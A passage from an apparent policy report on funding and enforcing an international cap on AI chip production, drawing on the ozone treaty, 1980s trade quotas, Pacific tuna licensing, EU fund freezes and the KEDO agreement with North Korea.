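The sums involved are also much larger for chips. The Multilateral Fund's largest budget was about $320 million a year. A 30 per cent cut in Nvidia's sales would cost the company alone some 300 times as much in gross profit, not counting any gain from higher prices. The lowest estimate of what a levy could raise in its first year is $21 billion. If states contributed that much each year instead, a 25 per cent American share would be more than $5 billion. The United States was due to pay the Multilateral Fund $39 million a year in 1997–1999, and in 2026 all the donors together promised $120 million a year in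 new money. A sizeable chip fund would probably have to be financed by the levy itself.

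## Whether to pay producing states, excluded states or displaced industries

The Multilateral Fund paid only developing countries that had to give up the same few chemicals. A chip fund would face claims from states that make chips, states that can only buy them, and firms and workers that lose business. The fund could not pay all these claims in full, because a cap costs buyers more than any levy can collect.

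### How the losses divide between states

In the competitive example with a cap of 8 million chips, buyers lose $200 billion a year and the scarcity rent is $160 billion. Suppose one state hosts all the chip makers and a quarter of the buyers, a second state (the large buyer) has half the buyers, and other states have the remaining quarter.

Without a levy, the producing state gains $160 billion as a seller and loses $50 billion as a buyer, a net gain of $110 billion. The large buyer loses $100 billion and the other states lose $50 billion. If governments instead tax away the whole rent and return it in proportion to what each state bought before the cap, every state loses, but by no more than $20 billion.

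| $ billion a year | Producing state | Large buyer | Other states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap without a levy | +110 | −100 | −50 | −40 |
| Rent taxed and returned by past purchases | −10 | −20 | −10 | −40 |
| Producing state compensated in full, others share the rest | 0 | −27 | −13 | −40 |
| Producing state and other states compensated in full | 0 | −40 | 0 | −40 |

The total is always −$40 billion. The table leaves out the benefit of lower AI risk, which under the participation condition has to make up for each state's remaining loss.

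Fully compensating the producing state takes $50 billion and leaves $110 billion to cover the other states' $150 billion in losses, or 73 cents for each dollar they lose. The producing state might still be dissatisfied, because it is no worse off than it would be without a cap but $110 billion worse off than under a cap with no levy. If it can limit its factories on its own, as OPEC's members limit their oil wells, it may compare its position with the untaxed cap rather than with having no cap.

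Dividing the tax revenue is much harder with a dominant seller. In the single-seller example, a cap of 4 million chips and a tax of $20,000 per chip cut the company's profit from $180 billion to $80 billion, while buyers lose $50 billion. A state that hosts the seller and a quarter of the buyers therefore loses $112.5 billion. The tax raises only $80 billion, so the producing state would still be worse off even if it received all the revenue, leaving nothing for anyone else.

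### Producing states

Producing states have the strongest bargaining position, since a cap fails if they don't police their factories. It is less clear whether they need to be paid, because the cap itself may enrich them.

The car trade of the 1980s shows how this can work. American carmakers wanted protection from Japanese competitors, and Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States from April 1981. *The Effects of U.S. Trade Protection for Autos and Steel* (Crandall, 1987) gives the limit as 1.68 million cars a year until March 1984 and 1.85 million the following year. The limit rose to 2.3 million in 1985 and stayed there for the rest of the decade (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2007).

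The export limit left the scarcity rent with the Japanese carmakers, which could sell fewer cars at a higher price, whereas a tariff would have raised money for the American government. Crandall estimates that by 1984 a Japanese car cost about $2,400 more in the United States than production costs and exchange rates would explain, or about $4.4 billion a year on 1.85 million cars. The Cato Institute's *Rewriting Protectionist History* cites a higher estimate by de Melo and Tarr, who calculated that ending the limit in 1984 would have made the United States $10 billion better off, $8 billion of which was rent going to Japanese producers. Their later paper, *Vers under Imperfect Competition and Foreign Direct Investment*, puts the cost of the limit about 10 per cent lower in its preferred model.

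The limit also benefited American carmakers, which it did not cover. Crandall estimates that it raised their prices by $750 to $1,000 a car in 1984–85. Chip makers outside a cap would likewise profit from the higher price.

In 1986 Japan's trade ministry extended the limit on car exports to America on its own initiative. This is only limited evidence that a producing state will enforce a limit that makes its companies richer. By then the yen had risen sharply and Japanese companies were building more cars in America, so the limit no longer reduced their sales much. They also had reason to fear that Congress would impose something worse.

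A levy would take away the profit that made past export limits attractive to exporting countries. When American politicians proposed auctioning import quotas in the 1980s, the Congressional Budget Office warned that foreign governments accepted export limits because their own producers kept the extra profit, and that those governments might retaliate if the United States took it. Feenstra (1989), in *Auctioning U.S. Import Quotas, Foreign Response, and Alternative Policies*, therefore estimated how much of the rent exporters would have to keep to be as well off as under free trade. He divided the profit they lost on reduced sales by the rent the quota created. A result below 1 means that the rent more than covers their loss.

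The last three rows of the table below show the same ratio for AI chips. It is Nvidia's $97 billion loss of gross profit from a 30 per cent cut, divided by the earlier estimate of rent at each elasticity, e.

| Product | Share of the rent needed to compensate producers |
|---|---|
| Steel | 0.2 |
| Cheese | at least 0.45 |
| Sugar | 0.8–1.1 |
| Textiles and clothing | 1.8 |
| AI chips, if e = 0.5 | 0.3 |
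| AI chips, if e = 1 | 0.75 |
| AI chips, if e = 2 | 1.6 |

Feenstra's models assume competitive industries and may overstate exporters' losses, so the rows are only loosely comparable. Still, they show how much the answer can vary. If e is 0.5, the levy could compensate Nvidia and leave more than two-thirds of the gross rent for others, but if e is 2, it couldn't compensate even Nvidia, let alone TSMC or the memory makers.

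Producing states can also turn against a cap as it tightens. Countries that held American sugar quotas used to favour strict limits, which kept the price high. By 1985 the limits were so tight that these countries joined American sugar users in lobbying for a lower support price, hoping to keep a market to sell to. Taiwan or South Korea might likewise welcome a mild cap and oppose a severe one.

Feenstra proposed letting exporters sell part of the quota untaxed and charging a tariff on the rest. In the chip example, the producing state could give its companies 2.5 million of the 8 million quotas free of the levy. At $20,000 each, these provide the $50 billion the state needs, and the levy on the other 5.5 million chips raises $110 billion. As with quotas reserved for an international body, no legislature has to approve a payment abroad. The producing state would still have to tax its chip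 makers if it wanted to compensate its own chip buyers.

The free quotas would have to be divided among several producing states, and each could hold out for more. The United States would have two claims, because it has both the main chip designer and many of the largest buyers. An American government might care more about cheap chips for its data centres than about Nvidia's profits, so different producing states could need quite different compensation.

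### Excluded states

Excluded states can argue that it is unfair to pay the higher price and earn none of the rent. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) denies that the country hosting a leading AI firm has the sole legitimate claim on the firm's profits, because workers, users, data and natural resources in many countries contribute to them. The argument is stronger for scarcity rent than for ordinary profit. Chip makers can say they earned their pre-cap margins by designing better chips, but the rent exists only because governments agreed to restrict supply.

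Fairness may not persuade a producing state to pay excluded states, but some of them could also damage the cap. At a price of $40,000 per chip, a factory could make money even if its costs were almost twice those of existing makers. Suppose an excluded state built a plant outside the cap that made 1 million chips a year at $30,000 each. Total supply would rise to 9 million and the price would fall to $35,000. The plant would earn $5 billion, and buyers in the excluded states would gain about $11 billion from the lower price. A $40 billion share of the levy, paid to the excluded states only while none of them built such a plant, would far exceed that combined gain of $16 billion.

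The car limit suggests that companies move production out of a cap's reach. *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit*, published by American Compass, a policy group sympathetic to the measure, credits it with creating a car industry in the American South, where Japanese companies built cars that did not count towards the limit. Advanced chip plants are far harder to build than car plants, so only a few rich excluded states could threaten to host production outside the cap. More excluded states could host smuggled chips or secret data centres. A fund that paid only the states able to make trouble would be cheap, but it would encourage others to gain that ability. Paying every excluded state under one formula would avoid this but cost more.

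#### Selling fishing days

Small states can support themselves by selling access to a capped resource. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), which include Kiribati, Tuvalu and Papua New Guinea, control the waters where much of the world's tuna swims. Each year they agree on how many days fleets with large nets may fish, divide the days among themselves and sell them to fishing companies, many of them foreign. In 2026 they set the total and each member's share for 2027 (PNA 2026).

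The members also agree on a minimum price, so that fleets can't play one island off against another. They raised it from $5,500 to $6,500 a day in 2013 (RNZ, *PNA members agree to increase fishing fees*, 2013), and by 2015 it was $8,000. That year they negotiated a deal for American vessels to pay higher fees for fewer days (Saving Seafood, 2015). Revenue reached $500 million in 2018 (SeafoodSource, *PNA posts record-setting USD 500 million in revenues for 2018*, 2019).

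For some members this is a great deal of money. Kiribati earned more than A$200 million from fishing licences in 2025, which was most of its government's income, according to APIBC's *Kiribati fisheries revenues underline central role of ocean economy* (2026). The report adds that the government has invested in monitoring its waters, since future revenue depends on fish stocks. Most of the profits from processing and selling tuna still go outside the islands.

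A chip treaty could similarly give excluded states quotas to sell. If the other states received a quarter of the 8 million quotas, they could sell their share to chip makers for $40 billion, as much as they would receive if the levy returned the rent in proportion to past purchases. An agreed minimum price would matter even more than it does for tuna, because a dominant chip maker would have few rivals bidding against it.

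Kiribati can arrest a boat that fishes without paying, but an excluded state couldn't stop a factory in Taiwan from making chips without its quotas. It would have to rely on Taiwan's government to do that. The tuna scheme is therefore a better guide to how producing states might behave than to how excluded ones could enforce a claim.

Some of the islands' income does depend on another government's promise. The United States has committed to pay $600 million in economic assistance over ten years to the Pacific island parties to a fisheries treaty. The second annual instalment of $60 million arrived in December 2025 (FFA 2026). The islands divide the money under their own arrangements, and a chip fund could let a regional group of excluded states do the same.

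### Displaced firms and workers

A cap can cut a supplier's sales steeply even if chip output doesn't fall. Suppose chip makers own 100 lithography machines, replace 20 each year and buy another 25 to expand. If the cap freezes output, the toolmaker's annual sales fall from 45 machines to 20, a drop of 56 per cent. Companies that build data centres would face the same problem, because much of their work comes from growth.

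The competitive example doesn't count these losses. Making 4 million fewer chips saves $80 billion a year, which would have paid for equipment, materials, energy and wages. The calculation assumes that the people and machines involved can earn as much doing something else. If they earned 20 per cent less, they would lose $16 billion a year in addition to the $40 billion in the table.

Some displaced companies and workers would need less help than others. A toolmaker such as ASML could still sell machines for making phone and computer chips. Its home state, the Netherlands, would also have a claim as a producing state, so paying the company separately could compensate the same loss twice. Construction workers can move to other projects, though perhaps not near home. The most vulnerable are probably specialised workers in towns that depend on one plant.

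The table already includes cloud customers, because they pay for the chips that cloud companies buy. A cloud company may profit from the cap, because the chips it already owns rise in value and it can charge customers more for using them. Compensating cloud companies for expensive chips without counting this gain would pay them for a loss that their customers bear.

Many discussions of AI and displaced workers concern people whose jobs AI takes over. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) suggests that shared revenue could support these workers. A chip cap would probably slow the loss of their jobs, so they would have no claim to compensation for the cap, however strong their case for other help.

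The trade debates of the 1980s offer a model for helping workers who lose from the cap itself. Economists who wanted to auction import quotas often proposed using the revenue to move workers out of protected industries, so that the protection could end. Feenstra calculated that his partly taxed quotas would raise between $0.67 billion and $1.55 billion a year for the United States, enough to fund a significant programme.

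Paying companies to rebuild a shrinking business looks less promising. Crandall ranked eleven American steel companies by how heavily they invested between 1975 and 1981. By 1987, four of the top five had started bankruptcy proceedings. Trade limits may not have been why they invested, but Crandall thought that any encouragement the limits gave would have been very harmful. A chip fund that helped a toolmaker keep factories open for customers it had lost would risk the same waste.

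Payments to displaced workers should therefore be temporary, while payments to states would have to last as long as the cap. National governments are better placed to pay the workers, since an international fund would struggle to check the earnings of individuals such as electricians who used to wire data centres. The treaty could let each government spend part of its own share on these payments.

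### Cash, chips or AI services

Research on AI benefit sharing, meaning efforts to give more countries access to AI's economic or social benefits, mostly assumes that AI is expanding. Dennis and colleagues divide the options into sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing money. A cap changes how these options compare because it limits how many chips there are to share.

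Money is the most flexible form of compensation. Recipients can spend it on chips or hospitals, and Dennis and colleagues expect them to prefer it to goods of equal value. They also recognise that donors might not provide it. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. Sending the money to governments raises worries about corruption, while sending it straight to individuals lets outsiders decide who benefits. A government could also spend the money on a chip plant not subject to the cap, so the fund would have to attach conditions.

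#### Guaranteed chips

A guarantee of chips is worth more to a government that fears being unable to buy them at any price. In the example, the treaty could let the other states keep buying the 3 million chips a year they bought before the cap, at the old price of $20,000. Their buyers would lose nothing. Everyone else would share 5 million chips instead of 6 million, and the price they pay would rise to about $46,700 per chip.

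The guarantee would waste some of the world's limited chip supply. The last chip sold under it would be worth $20,000 to its buyer, while a buyer elsewhere would have paid $46,700. Compared with selling all 8 million chips at one price, the guarantee would lose about $13 billion in value a year. Letting recipients resell their chips would prevent this waste, but it would turn the guarantee into a cash payment and make the chips harder for inspectors to track.

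Many recipients also lack the reliable electricity, internet connections and engineers needed to use chips well. Dennis and colleagues therefore see advantages in renting out computing power over the internet, which a provider can adjust to a country's needs or withdraw. They also mention a shared pool modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, where member states use equipment that few could afford alone. Under a cap, a pool would also keep scarce chips busy and give inspectors fewer sites to visit.

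#### AI services

States could share access to AI systems instead of the hardware. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that the market serves poorly. Sharing access suits a cap that aims to prevent dangerous AI, since users can run an approved model without being able to train a new one. Providers can also block harmful uses, though not perfectly.

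Access to AI services could be valuable where prices are high compared with incomes. Dennis and colleagues calculate that in January 2025 a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least 20 per cent of average income in low-income countries. At that price, $40 billion a year would pay for about 167 million subscriptions. But serving so many new users would take chips away from others or make chips more expensive, so the fund could not buy everyone access at today's prices.

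Services also leave the recipient dependent on a foreign provider. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could break its promise after others had built public services around its AI, or threaten to cut them off over an unrelated dispute. A state that had accepted AI services in return for not building its own industry could then be left with neither the services nor the industry. Cash is less risky in this respect because the recipient can save it. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* also cautions that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems.

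Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list sharing AI resources and technology as one way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. But a few of those states might use them to catch up. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap between rivals, encouraging the weaker one to race. For states that might try to catch up, cash and approved services are safer than chips. For most excluded states, cash with an option to buy some computing power from a shared pool would probably be worth the most per dollar.

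### Payments that reward the wrong thing

Whatever form the payments take, the fund has to decide how much each recipient has lost. If it chooses a bad measure, it can end up paying people to cause the problem it is meant to solve, as happened with some carbon credits issued under the Kyoto Protocol.

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that destroyed one tonne could earn thousands of carbon credits. Destroying the gas was cheap, and according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), factories made up to five times as much profit from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

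Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and could keep its waste to 2 per cent, or 200 tonnes. If it runs less carefully and the waste rises to 3 per cent, it can destroy another 100 tonnes and earn up to 1.17 million more credits, worth €11.7 million at €10 each. It can also earn more credits by making more HCFC-22, even if nobody needs it.

Factories seem to have responded in both ways. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The campaign group EIA (2010) reported that several plants made exactly as much HCFC-22 each year as was eligible for credits. According to NRDC's *The Curious Case of HFC-23*, surplus HCFC-22 lowered its price, which gave industries less reason to switch to safer chemicals and worked against the ozone treaty. The World Bank, which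 had invested in these credits, defended the rules. The limits on eligible output contained the damage, and factories earned nothing for destroying gas above them, but the limits also gave factories a target to produce up to.

A chip fund could make the same mistake by paying states for capacity they leave unused. In the earlier example, $12,000 of a chip's cost repays investors for the factory. If the fund paid more than that for every chip a state could make but didn't, building factories and never running them would be profitable. Compensating buyers for each chip would also fail. With supply fixed, a rebate of $5,000 a chip would let buyers bid the price up to $45,000, and the chip makers would end up with the money.

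The fund should therefore base payments on something the recipient can no longer change, such as its output or purchases in a past year. Schneider proposed a similar remedy for HFC-23, which was to use an ambitious benchmark for how much waste a factory should produce instead of the amount it actually produced.

The base year must also end before anyone expects it to count. American steel imports rose from 17.1 million tons in 1983 to 26.2 million in 1984, and Crandall had no doubt that exporters were shipping more because they expected new quotas to reflect recent market shares. Chip makers would have the same reason to expand while a treaty was being negotiated.

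An old baseline could greatly understate claims in such a fast-growing industry. Nvidia's data-centre sales more than doubled in a year, so a claim based on output two years earlier could be less than a quarter of one based on current output. The treaty could reduce this problem by using the old figures only to set each state's share of the payments and basing the total on the current rent. China would still have grounds to object, because its chip industry started late and would be measured at its smallest.

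## Withholding payments to enforce the cap

Payments can help to enforce a cap as well as attract members, because a state that breaks the rules can lose them. The threat of losing them deters a breach if

q × V + F > G

where q is the chance that inspectors detect the breach and V is the present value of the payments the state would then lose. F is the expected cost of other penalties, such as trade restrictions, and G is what the state gains from the breach. Present value is what future money is worth today. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, $110 next year is worth $100 now.

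Suppose a state receives $5 billion a year and would lose all future payments if caught breaking the cap, and inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of catching it. At a 10 per cent discount rate, payments that continue for ever are worth $50 billion, so the expected loss from cheating is $30 billion. If the state expects the agreement to end in three years, the remaining payments are worth $12.4 billion and the expected loss is only about $7.5 billion.

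| Payments expected for | Present value ($ billion) | Threat if the payments stop at once ($ billion) | Threat if detection takes two years ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 3 years | 12.4 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 years | 30.7 | 18.4 | 13.2 |
| Ever | 50.0 | 30.0 | 24.8 |

In the competitive chip example, a maker earns about $20,000 on each chip it hides from inspectors. A threat to withhold $7.5 billion would fail to deter a breach of more than about 370,000 chips, which is less than 5 per cent of the cap. A threat to withhold $30 billion would exceed the most a state could earn commercially from hidden chips in one year. Hidden chips lower the price, so even the most profitable number, 2 million, would earn only $20 billion.

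Doubts about the fund weaken the threat too. If a state thinks the agreement has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the threat falls from $30 billion to $8 billion, almost as low as with a fixed three-year term. A budget cut like the one the Multilateral Fund's donors made in 2026 would therefore weaken a chip fund's power to deter, even if every state were still complying.

### States that pay in more than they receive

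Withholding payments gives the fund no leverage over a state that collects the levy itself and passes on more than it gets back. Suppose a producing state sends the fund $12 billion a year and receives $5 billion. If the fund stops paying, the state can keep the levy and end up $7 billion a year better off.

A state whose companies pay the levy through the price of imported chips may also contribute more than it receives, but it can't keep the levy, because another government collects it at the factory. The threat of withholding payments is therefore weakest against producing states, whose factories are the ones that could exceed the cap.

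One answer is a bond, a sum that a state deposits when it joins and forfeits if it is caught cheating. If a breach is worth $7.5 billion to the state and has a 60 per cent chance of being detected, the bond must be at least $12.5 billion (7.5/0.6) to deter it. Unlike a stream of payments, the bond remains an equally strong deterrent until the agreement ends, provided the state gets it back only after a final inspection. If the deposit earns the state 4 per cent in safe investments and the state could have earned 10 per cent elsewhere, the bond costs it $750 million a year.

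A state could instead place its levy revenue in escrow, where an outside custodian would hold it until the state had met agreed conditions. If the state in the example paid in its $12 billion a year and the custodian released each payment after three years, $36 billion would eventually be at stake. Because the account would start empty, a state could deposit a bond on joining and take it back gradually as the account filled.

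Either arrangement needs a custodian that the depositor cannot control. An American deposit in an American bank, for example, would be a weak bond. But Western governments have blocked roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves since 2022, which gives China a good reason not to leave a large deposit in the West. Several custodians in different countries could each hold part of the deposit and follow the same release rule. Members should not share a forfeited bond among themselves, because they would then profit from finding one another guilty.

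Even a willing state could not post a bond large enough to deter every breach. On Aarne and Petrie's figures, the prospect of winning an AI race could be worth trillions of dollars to a great power. Bonds are better suited to deterring breaches that states commit for commercial gain.

### How withholding has worked

| Case | Money at stake | Trigger | Who decided | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
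| Russia, 1995–2000 | $60 million grant | Missing the deadline to give up CFCs | Ozone treaty members and a separate fund | Supplied data, limited exports and stopped production late |
| Poland, 2021–2024 | €35 billion at first | Political control of judges | European Commission, EU governments and the EU's court | Made partial changes, then elected a new government |
| Hungary, from 2022 | €6.3 billion, and more under other rules | Corruption risks in public contracts | EU governments | Passed some reforms and threatened vetoes |
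| North Korea, 2002 | Oil worth about $100 million a year, and two reactors | A suspected uranium programme | The four members of a consortium's board | Restarted a reactor and expelled inspectors |

#### Tranches under the ozone treaty

The Multilateral Fund pays for many national phase-outs in instalments, and the agreements allow its Executive Committee to deduct money for each kilogram above a country's annual limit. Many agreements on HCFCs set the deduction at $180 per kilogram, weighted by damage to the ozone layer. A kilogram of the refrigerant HCFC-22 counts as 0.055 kilograms, so the penalty is about $10 per actual kilogram. That is probably more than the gas was worth in most developing countries. But the committee doesn't have to make the deduction, so a country over its limit can still argue for leniency.

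The threat of losing money has worked to get countries to report data. In 1994 the treaty's members decided to cut off funding for developing countries that failed to report how much of the chemicals they had used in their base years. Mauritania, which had not reported, then did so. Reporting takes a government little effort, so even a small grant was enough to make it worthwhile.

#### Russia and the ozone treaty

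In May 1995 Russia told the other members that it could not meet the treaty's January 1996 deadline for giving up CFCs. It asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its exports. Russia used too much of the chemicals to qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so it turned to the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund for environmental projects.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, of December 1995, recommended aid for Russia but required it to settle any problems with the treaty's Implementation Committee, ten states that examine breaches, before each payment. It also restricted Russia's exports. Russia objected and demanded a vote, but the meeting adopted the decision "by consensus" anyway. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, calls this practice "consensus minus one" and thinks any system that singles out a defaulting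 state clearly needs such a rule.

The GEF split its money into three tranches, the first of $8.6 million. It approved the second on condition that the Ozone Secretariat first confirm that Russia had answered the committee's questions satisfactorily. Russia had ignored repeated requests for its base-year data, or even estimates, and supplied the full figures only after the committee refused to approve its plan without them.

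Russia still broke the treaty, using 13,955 tonnes of the chemicals in 1996, weighted by ozone damage, when it should have used almost none. But in 1998 the members agreed to keep treating Russia like a party in good standing, and to keep giving it aid, as long as it met a new timetable. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* set limits in tonnes for 1999 and an end to production by June 2000, and warned that trade measures might follow if Russia missed them.

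Production then rose from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 tonnes in 2000, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). It stopped at the end of 2000, about half a year late, after foreign governments and the GEF had agreed to pay $26.2 million to close the factories. Most of this money compensated seven companies, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*.

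So the conditions on the aid got Russia to supply information and agree to a timetable, but ending production took a separate payment. Werksman notes that Russia had complied up to 1995 only because its industry had collapsed. Other states resented the leniency. In Down To Earth's *A bracketed meeting in Geneva*, a member of the Indian delegation complains of "kid-glove treatment".

The case of Altaivitaminy, a Russian maker of medical aerosols, shows why a fund should pay only after a state complies. The company used a grant to install modern equipment but kept using ozone-depleting propellant. The World Bank concluded that the Russian government should repay at least part of the money, but by then the Bank had none of the grant left to withhold.

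#### EU money for Poland and Hungary

The European Union has withheld far larger sums. In June 2022 it approved €35 billion of grants and loans to help Poland recover from the pandemic, but would pay only after Poland undid rules that let politicians discipline judges. The EU's Court of Justice had also begun fining Poland €1 million a day over the same rules in late 2021, and later halved the rate. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, deducted more than €500 million from other money it owed Poland.

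The Polish government replaced the disciplinary body, but the Commission did not consider this enough. Poles voted the governing parties out in October 2023. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, including regional funds. It based this decision on the new government's reform plan, although most of the disputed laws were still in force. The frozen money may have influenced some voters, but nobody can say how much.

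EU governments suspended €6.3 billion of regional funds for Hungary in December 2022, mainly because of the risk that officials would misuse EU money through corrupt public contracts. The Commission had proposed suspending €7.5 billion. The governments could act by a qualified majority, which takes 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. An older procedure, which could have taken away Hungary's vote in the EU, required all the other states to agree, and Poland had promised to block it.

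Hungary set up an anti-corruption authority and changed some of its laws on courts. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion that it had held back under separate rules, saying the court reforms met its conditions. But the release came a day before a summit at which Hungary was threatening to veto membership talks with Ukraine, and the European Parliament later sued the Commission over the release. The original suspension stayed in place, and at the end of 2024 Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion of the suspended money because a deadline for using it had passed.

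Both countries received much more from the EU than they paid in. The same threat would have meant little to Germany, the largest net contributor.

#### Oil and reactors for North Korea

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze the reactors that could supply plutonium for nuclear weapons. In return, an international consortium called KEDO was to build it two reactors less suited to making weapons and deliver 500,000 tonnes of heating oil a year until the first was ready. Japan and South Korea paid for most of the reactor work and the United States contributed to the oil, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. The yearly cost of the oil rose from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

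The payers broke their side of the deal first, at least on timing. A U.S. Senate subcommittee heard that by 1998 KEDO was $47 million in debt and late with the oil. North Korea, the recipient, could also withhold its side of the deal, and it responded by starting maintenance work at its closed plutonium separation plant.

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. That account was disputed. A journalist cited in *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea* (Kerr, 2002), who had visited the country, thought the North Koreans might have claimed only a right to nuclear weapons. The American government decided on 13 November to halt the oil shipments, according to VOA, and put this to its partners the next day. KEDO's board, made up of the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Union,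 agreed after a protracted debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea* (2002). The board let one last tanker through but made further shipments depend on "concrete and credible actions to dismantle completely" the uranium programme (KEDO, 2002).

North Korea barred KEDO from checking how it used the oil. On 12 December it wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that it would lift the freeze the next day, citing the end of the oil deliveries (Atomic Archive, *Letter from the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2003). By 21 December North Korea had cut most of the seals at its reactor (IAEA, 2002), and it then told the inspectors to leave. It restarted the reactor and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2006 it tested its first nuclear weapon.

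KEDO suspended work on the reactors from December 2003. The United States wanted to abandon them, but South Korea, which had invested heavily, insisted on a one-year pause, according to Arms Control Today's *KEDO Suspends Construction of Nuclear Reactors*. North Korea demanded compensation and refused to let KEDO remove its equipment.

The oil was worth too little to deter a state that wanted nuclear weapons. Even an endless supply, at $100 million a year, would have had a present value of $1 billion at a 10 per cent discount rate. North Korea also feared an American attack, which no amount of oil would have prevented. It might have restarted the reactor whatever KEDO did. But the cut-off punished a suspected breach involving uranium by ending the payments for a freeze on plutonium, which inspectors could still verify. This removed North Korea's reason to keep the freeze and gave it a public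 justification for ending it.

### Why a fund might not carry out its threat

Withholding money can make it harder for a state to comply. The ozone treaty's experts expected Russia to take up to four years longer to comply without aid. They also saw that refusing aid might speed up compliance by bankrupting the companies that used the chemicals, but thousands of people would lose their jobs. This problem is smaller for chips, since a factory doesn't need a grant to make fewer of them. But withholding money for customs officers, meters and inspections can still make compliance harder, so a fund should keep paying for them during a dispute.

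Donors may also keep paying because they want something else from the recipient, as the timing of the Hungarian release suggests. A chip fund would often be in this position, because the cap cannot work without the producing states. If a state thinks there is only an even chance that the fund will stop its payments, its expected loss is $15 billion under the $30 billion threat and less than $4 billion under the $7.5 billion threat.

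A producing state could also threaten to leave. The calculation so far has assumed that a state would lose the whole $5 billion, but a state that can leave loses only the amount by which membership was better than leaving. In the three-state example, State C needs $70 billion a year to join. If the fund pays exactly that, stopping the payments costs C nothing, because it can leave and be just as well off. The same is true of any state that is paid only its minimum, so the fund can't pressure it by withholding payments. If the fund pays C $75 billion, C would lose $5 billion a year. Creating the threats in the first table would therefore take a payment of $75 billion, not $5 billion.

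### Designing the cuts

A treaty can make it harder for donors to ignore a breach by stopping payments automatically. If inspectors reported a breach, the cut would take effect unless, say, two-thirds of members voted against it. In Hungary's case, by contrast, a majority had to vote to suspend the money, and the governments reduced the amount to be withheld before agreeing. The Commission's deductions from Poland's money were closer to an automatic rule, because the court had already set the fine.

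Automatic cuts need a reliable finding to trigger them, and North Korea's disputed admission would not have been one. The Russian case was better arranged, because one body judged compliance and another held the money. A chip treaty could similarly have its inspectorate report the facts, a separate panel rule on them, and the fund cut payments according to a published schedule.

Mistakes would be expensive if the fund cut off all of a state's payments at once. Suppose a state that complies with the cap has a 5 per cent chance each year of a false finding that permanently ends its payments. If it stands to lose $50 billion of future payments, its expected loss is $2.5 billion a year, half of what it receives, so it might reasonably decide not to join.

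Cutting payments in proportion to the breach reduces this risk. If each hidden chip earns $20,000 and inspectors find 60 per cent of them, deducting about $33,000 for each one found removes the profit. A state caught with 1,000 extra chips would lose $33 million and still have almost all of its $5 billion annual payment to lose. After a total cut-off, it would have no financial reason to stop at 1,000. Deductions would use up the year's payment at 150,000 chips, and the fund could carry any excess into later years. A state that hid chips to train a dangerous AI system would value them at far more than $20,000 each, so the schedule would also need much heavier penalties for secret data centres.

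The fund should resume payments quickly once inspectors confirm that the state has stopped, but it should not return everything it withheld. If it returned the full $5 billion after a year, the state would have lost only the use of the money for that year, worth about $450 million. Hungary's expired €1 billion was a more serious penalty because the loss was permanent. The fund could keep the deduction for the chips already made and release the rest.

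States also need to know in advance what they must do to have payments restored. The ozone treaty gave Russia annual limits in tonnes and closing dates, so it could keep receiving aid by making partial progress. KEDO demanded the complete dismantling of a programme whose existence North Korea disputed, and offered no oil for anything less.

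## Paying for an international inspection body from a chip levy

Cutting off a state's payments deters cheating only if inspectors can detect it, and the inspectors need their own budget. That budget would be small compared with the other sums in a chip treaty. An inspectorate costing $1 billion a year would require a levy of $125 on each of the 8 million chips in the competitive example, or about 0.6 per cent of the $160 billion rent. It is harder to fund inspectors from a levy without making them dependent on the chip output they police or on the few governments that collect the money.

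### What the inspectors would do

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would create a technical body with separate divisions for tracking chips, checking how data centres use them, policing research and handling intelligence.

Besides tracking new chips as they leave the factories, this body would keep a register. States would have 120 days to list every cluster above the sixteen-H100 limit, with its location and, where available, its chips' serial numbers, and would then update the list at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval, and broken chips would stay on the register until the body had certified their destruction.

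Data centres would need continuous monitoring by resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. The inspection body's staff could also rerun a computing job to check that it was what the operator had declared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that rerunning jobs requires a data centre that every side trusts not to leak secrets, which they call a tall order. That data centre would be the chip treaty's equivalent of the laboratories where nuclear inspectors analyse samples.

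The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each member state, with access to a suspected site within 24 hours. Analysts would have to use satellite images, whistleblowers' reports and intelligence from governments to decide which suspicions justified an inspection. The United States and China would also each run their own verification programme, so the technical body's budget would exclude a good part of the total cost.

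### A rough estimate of the cost

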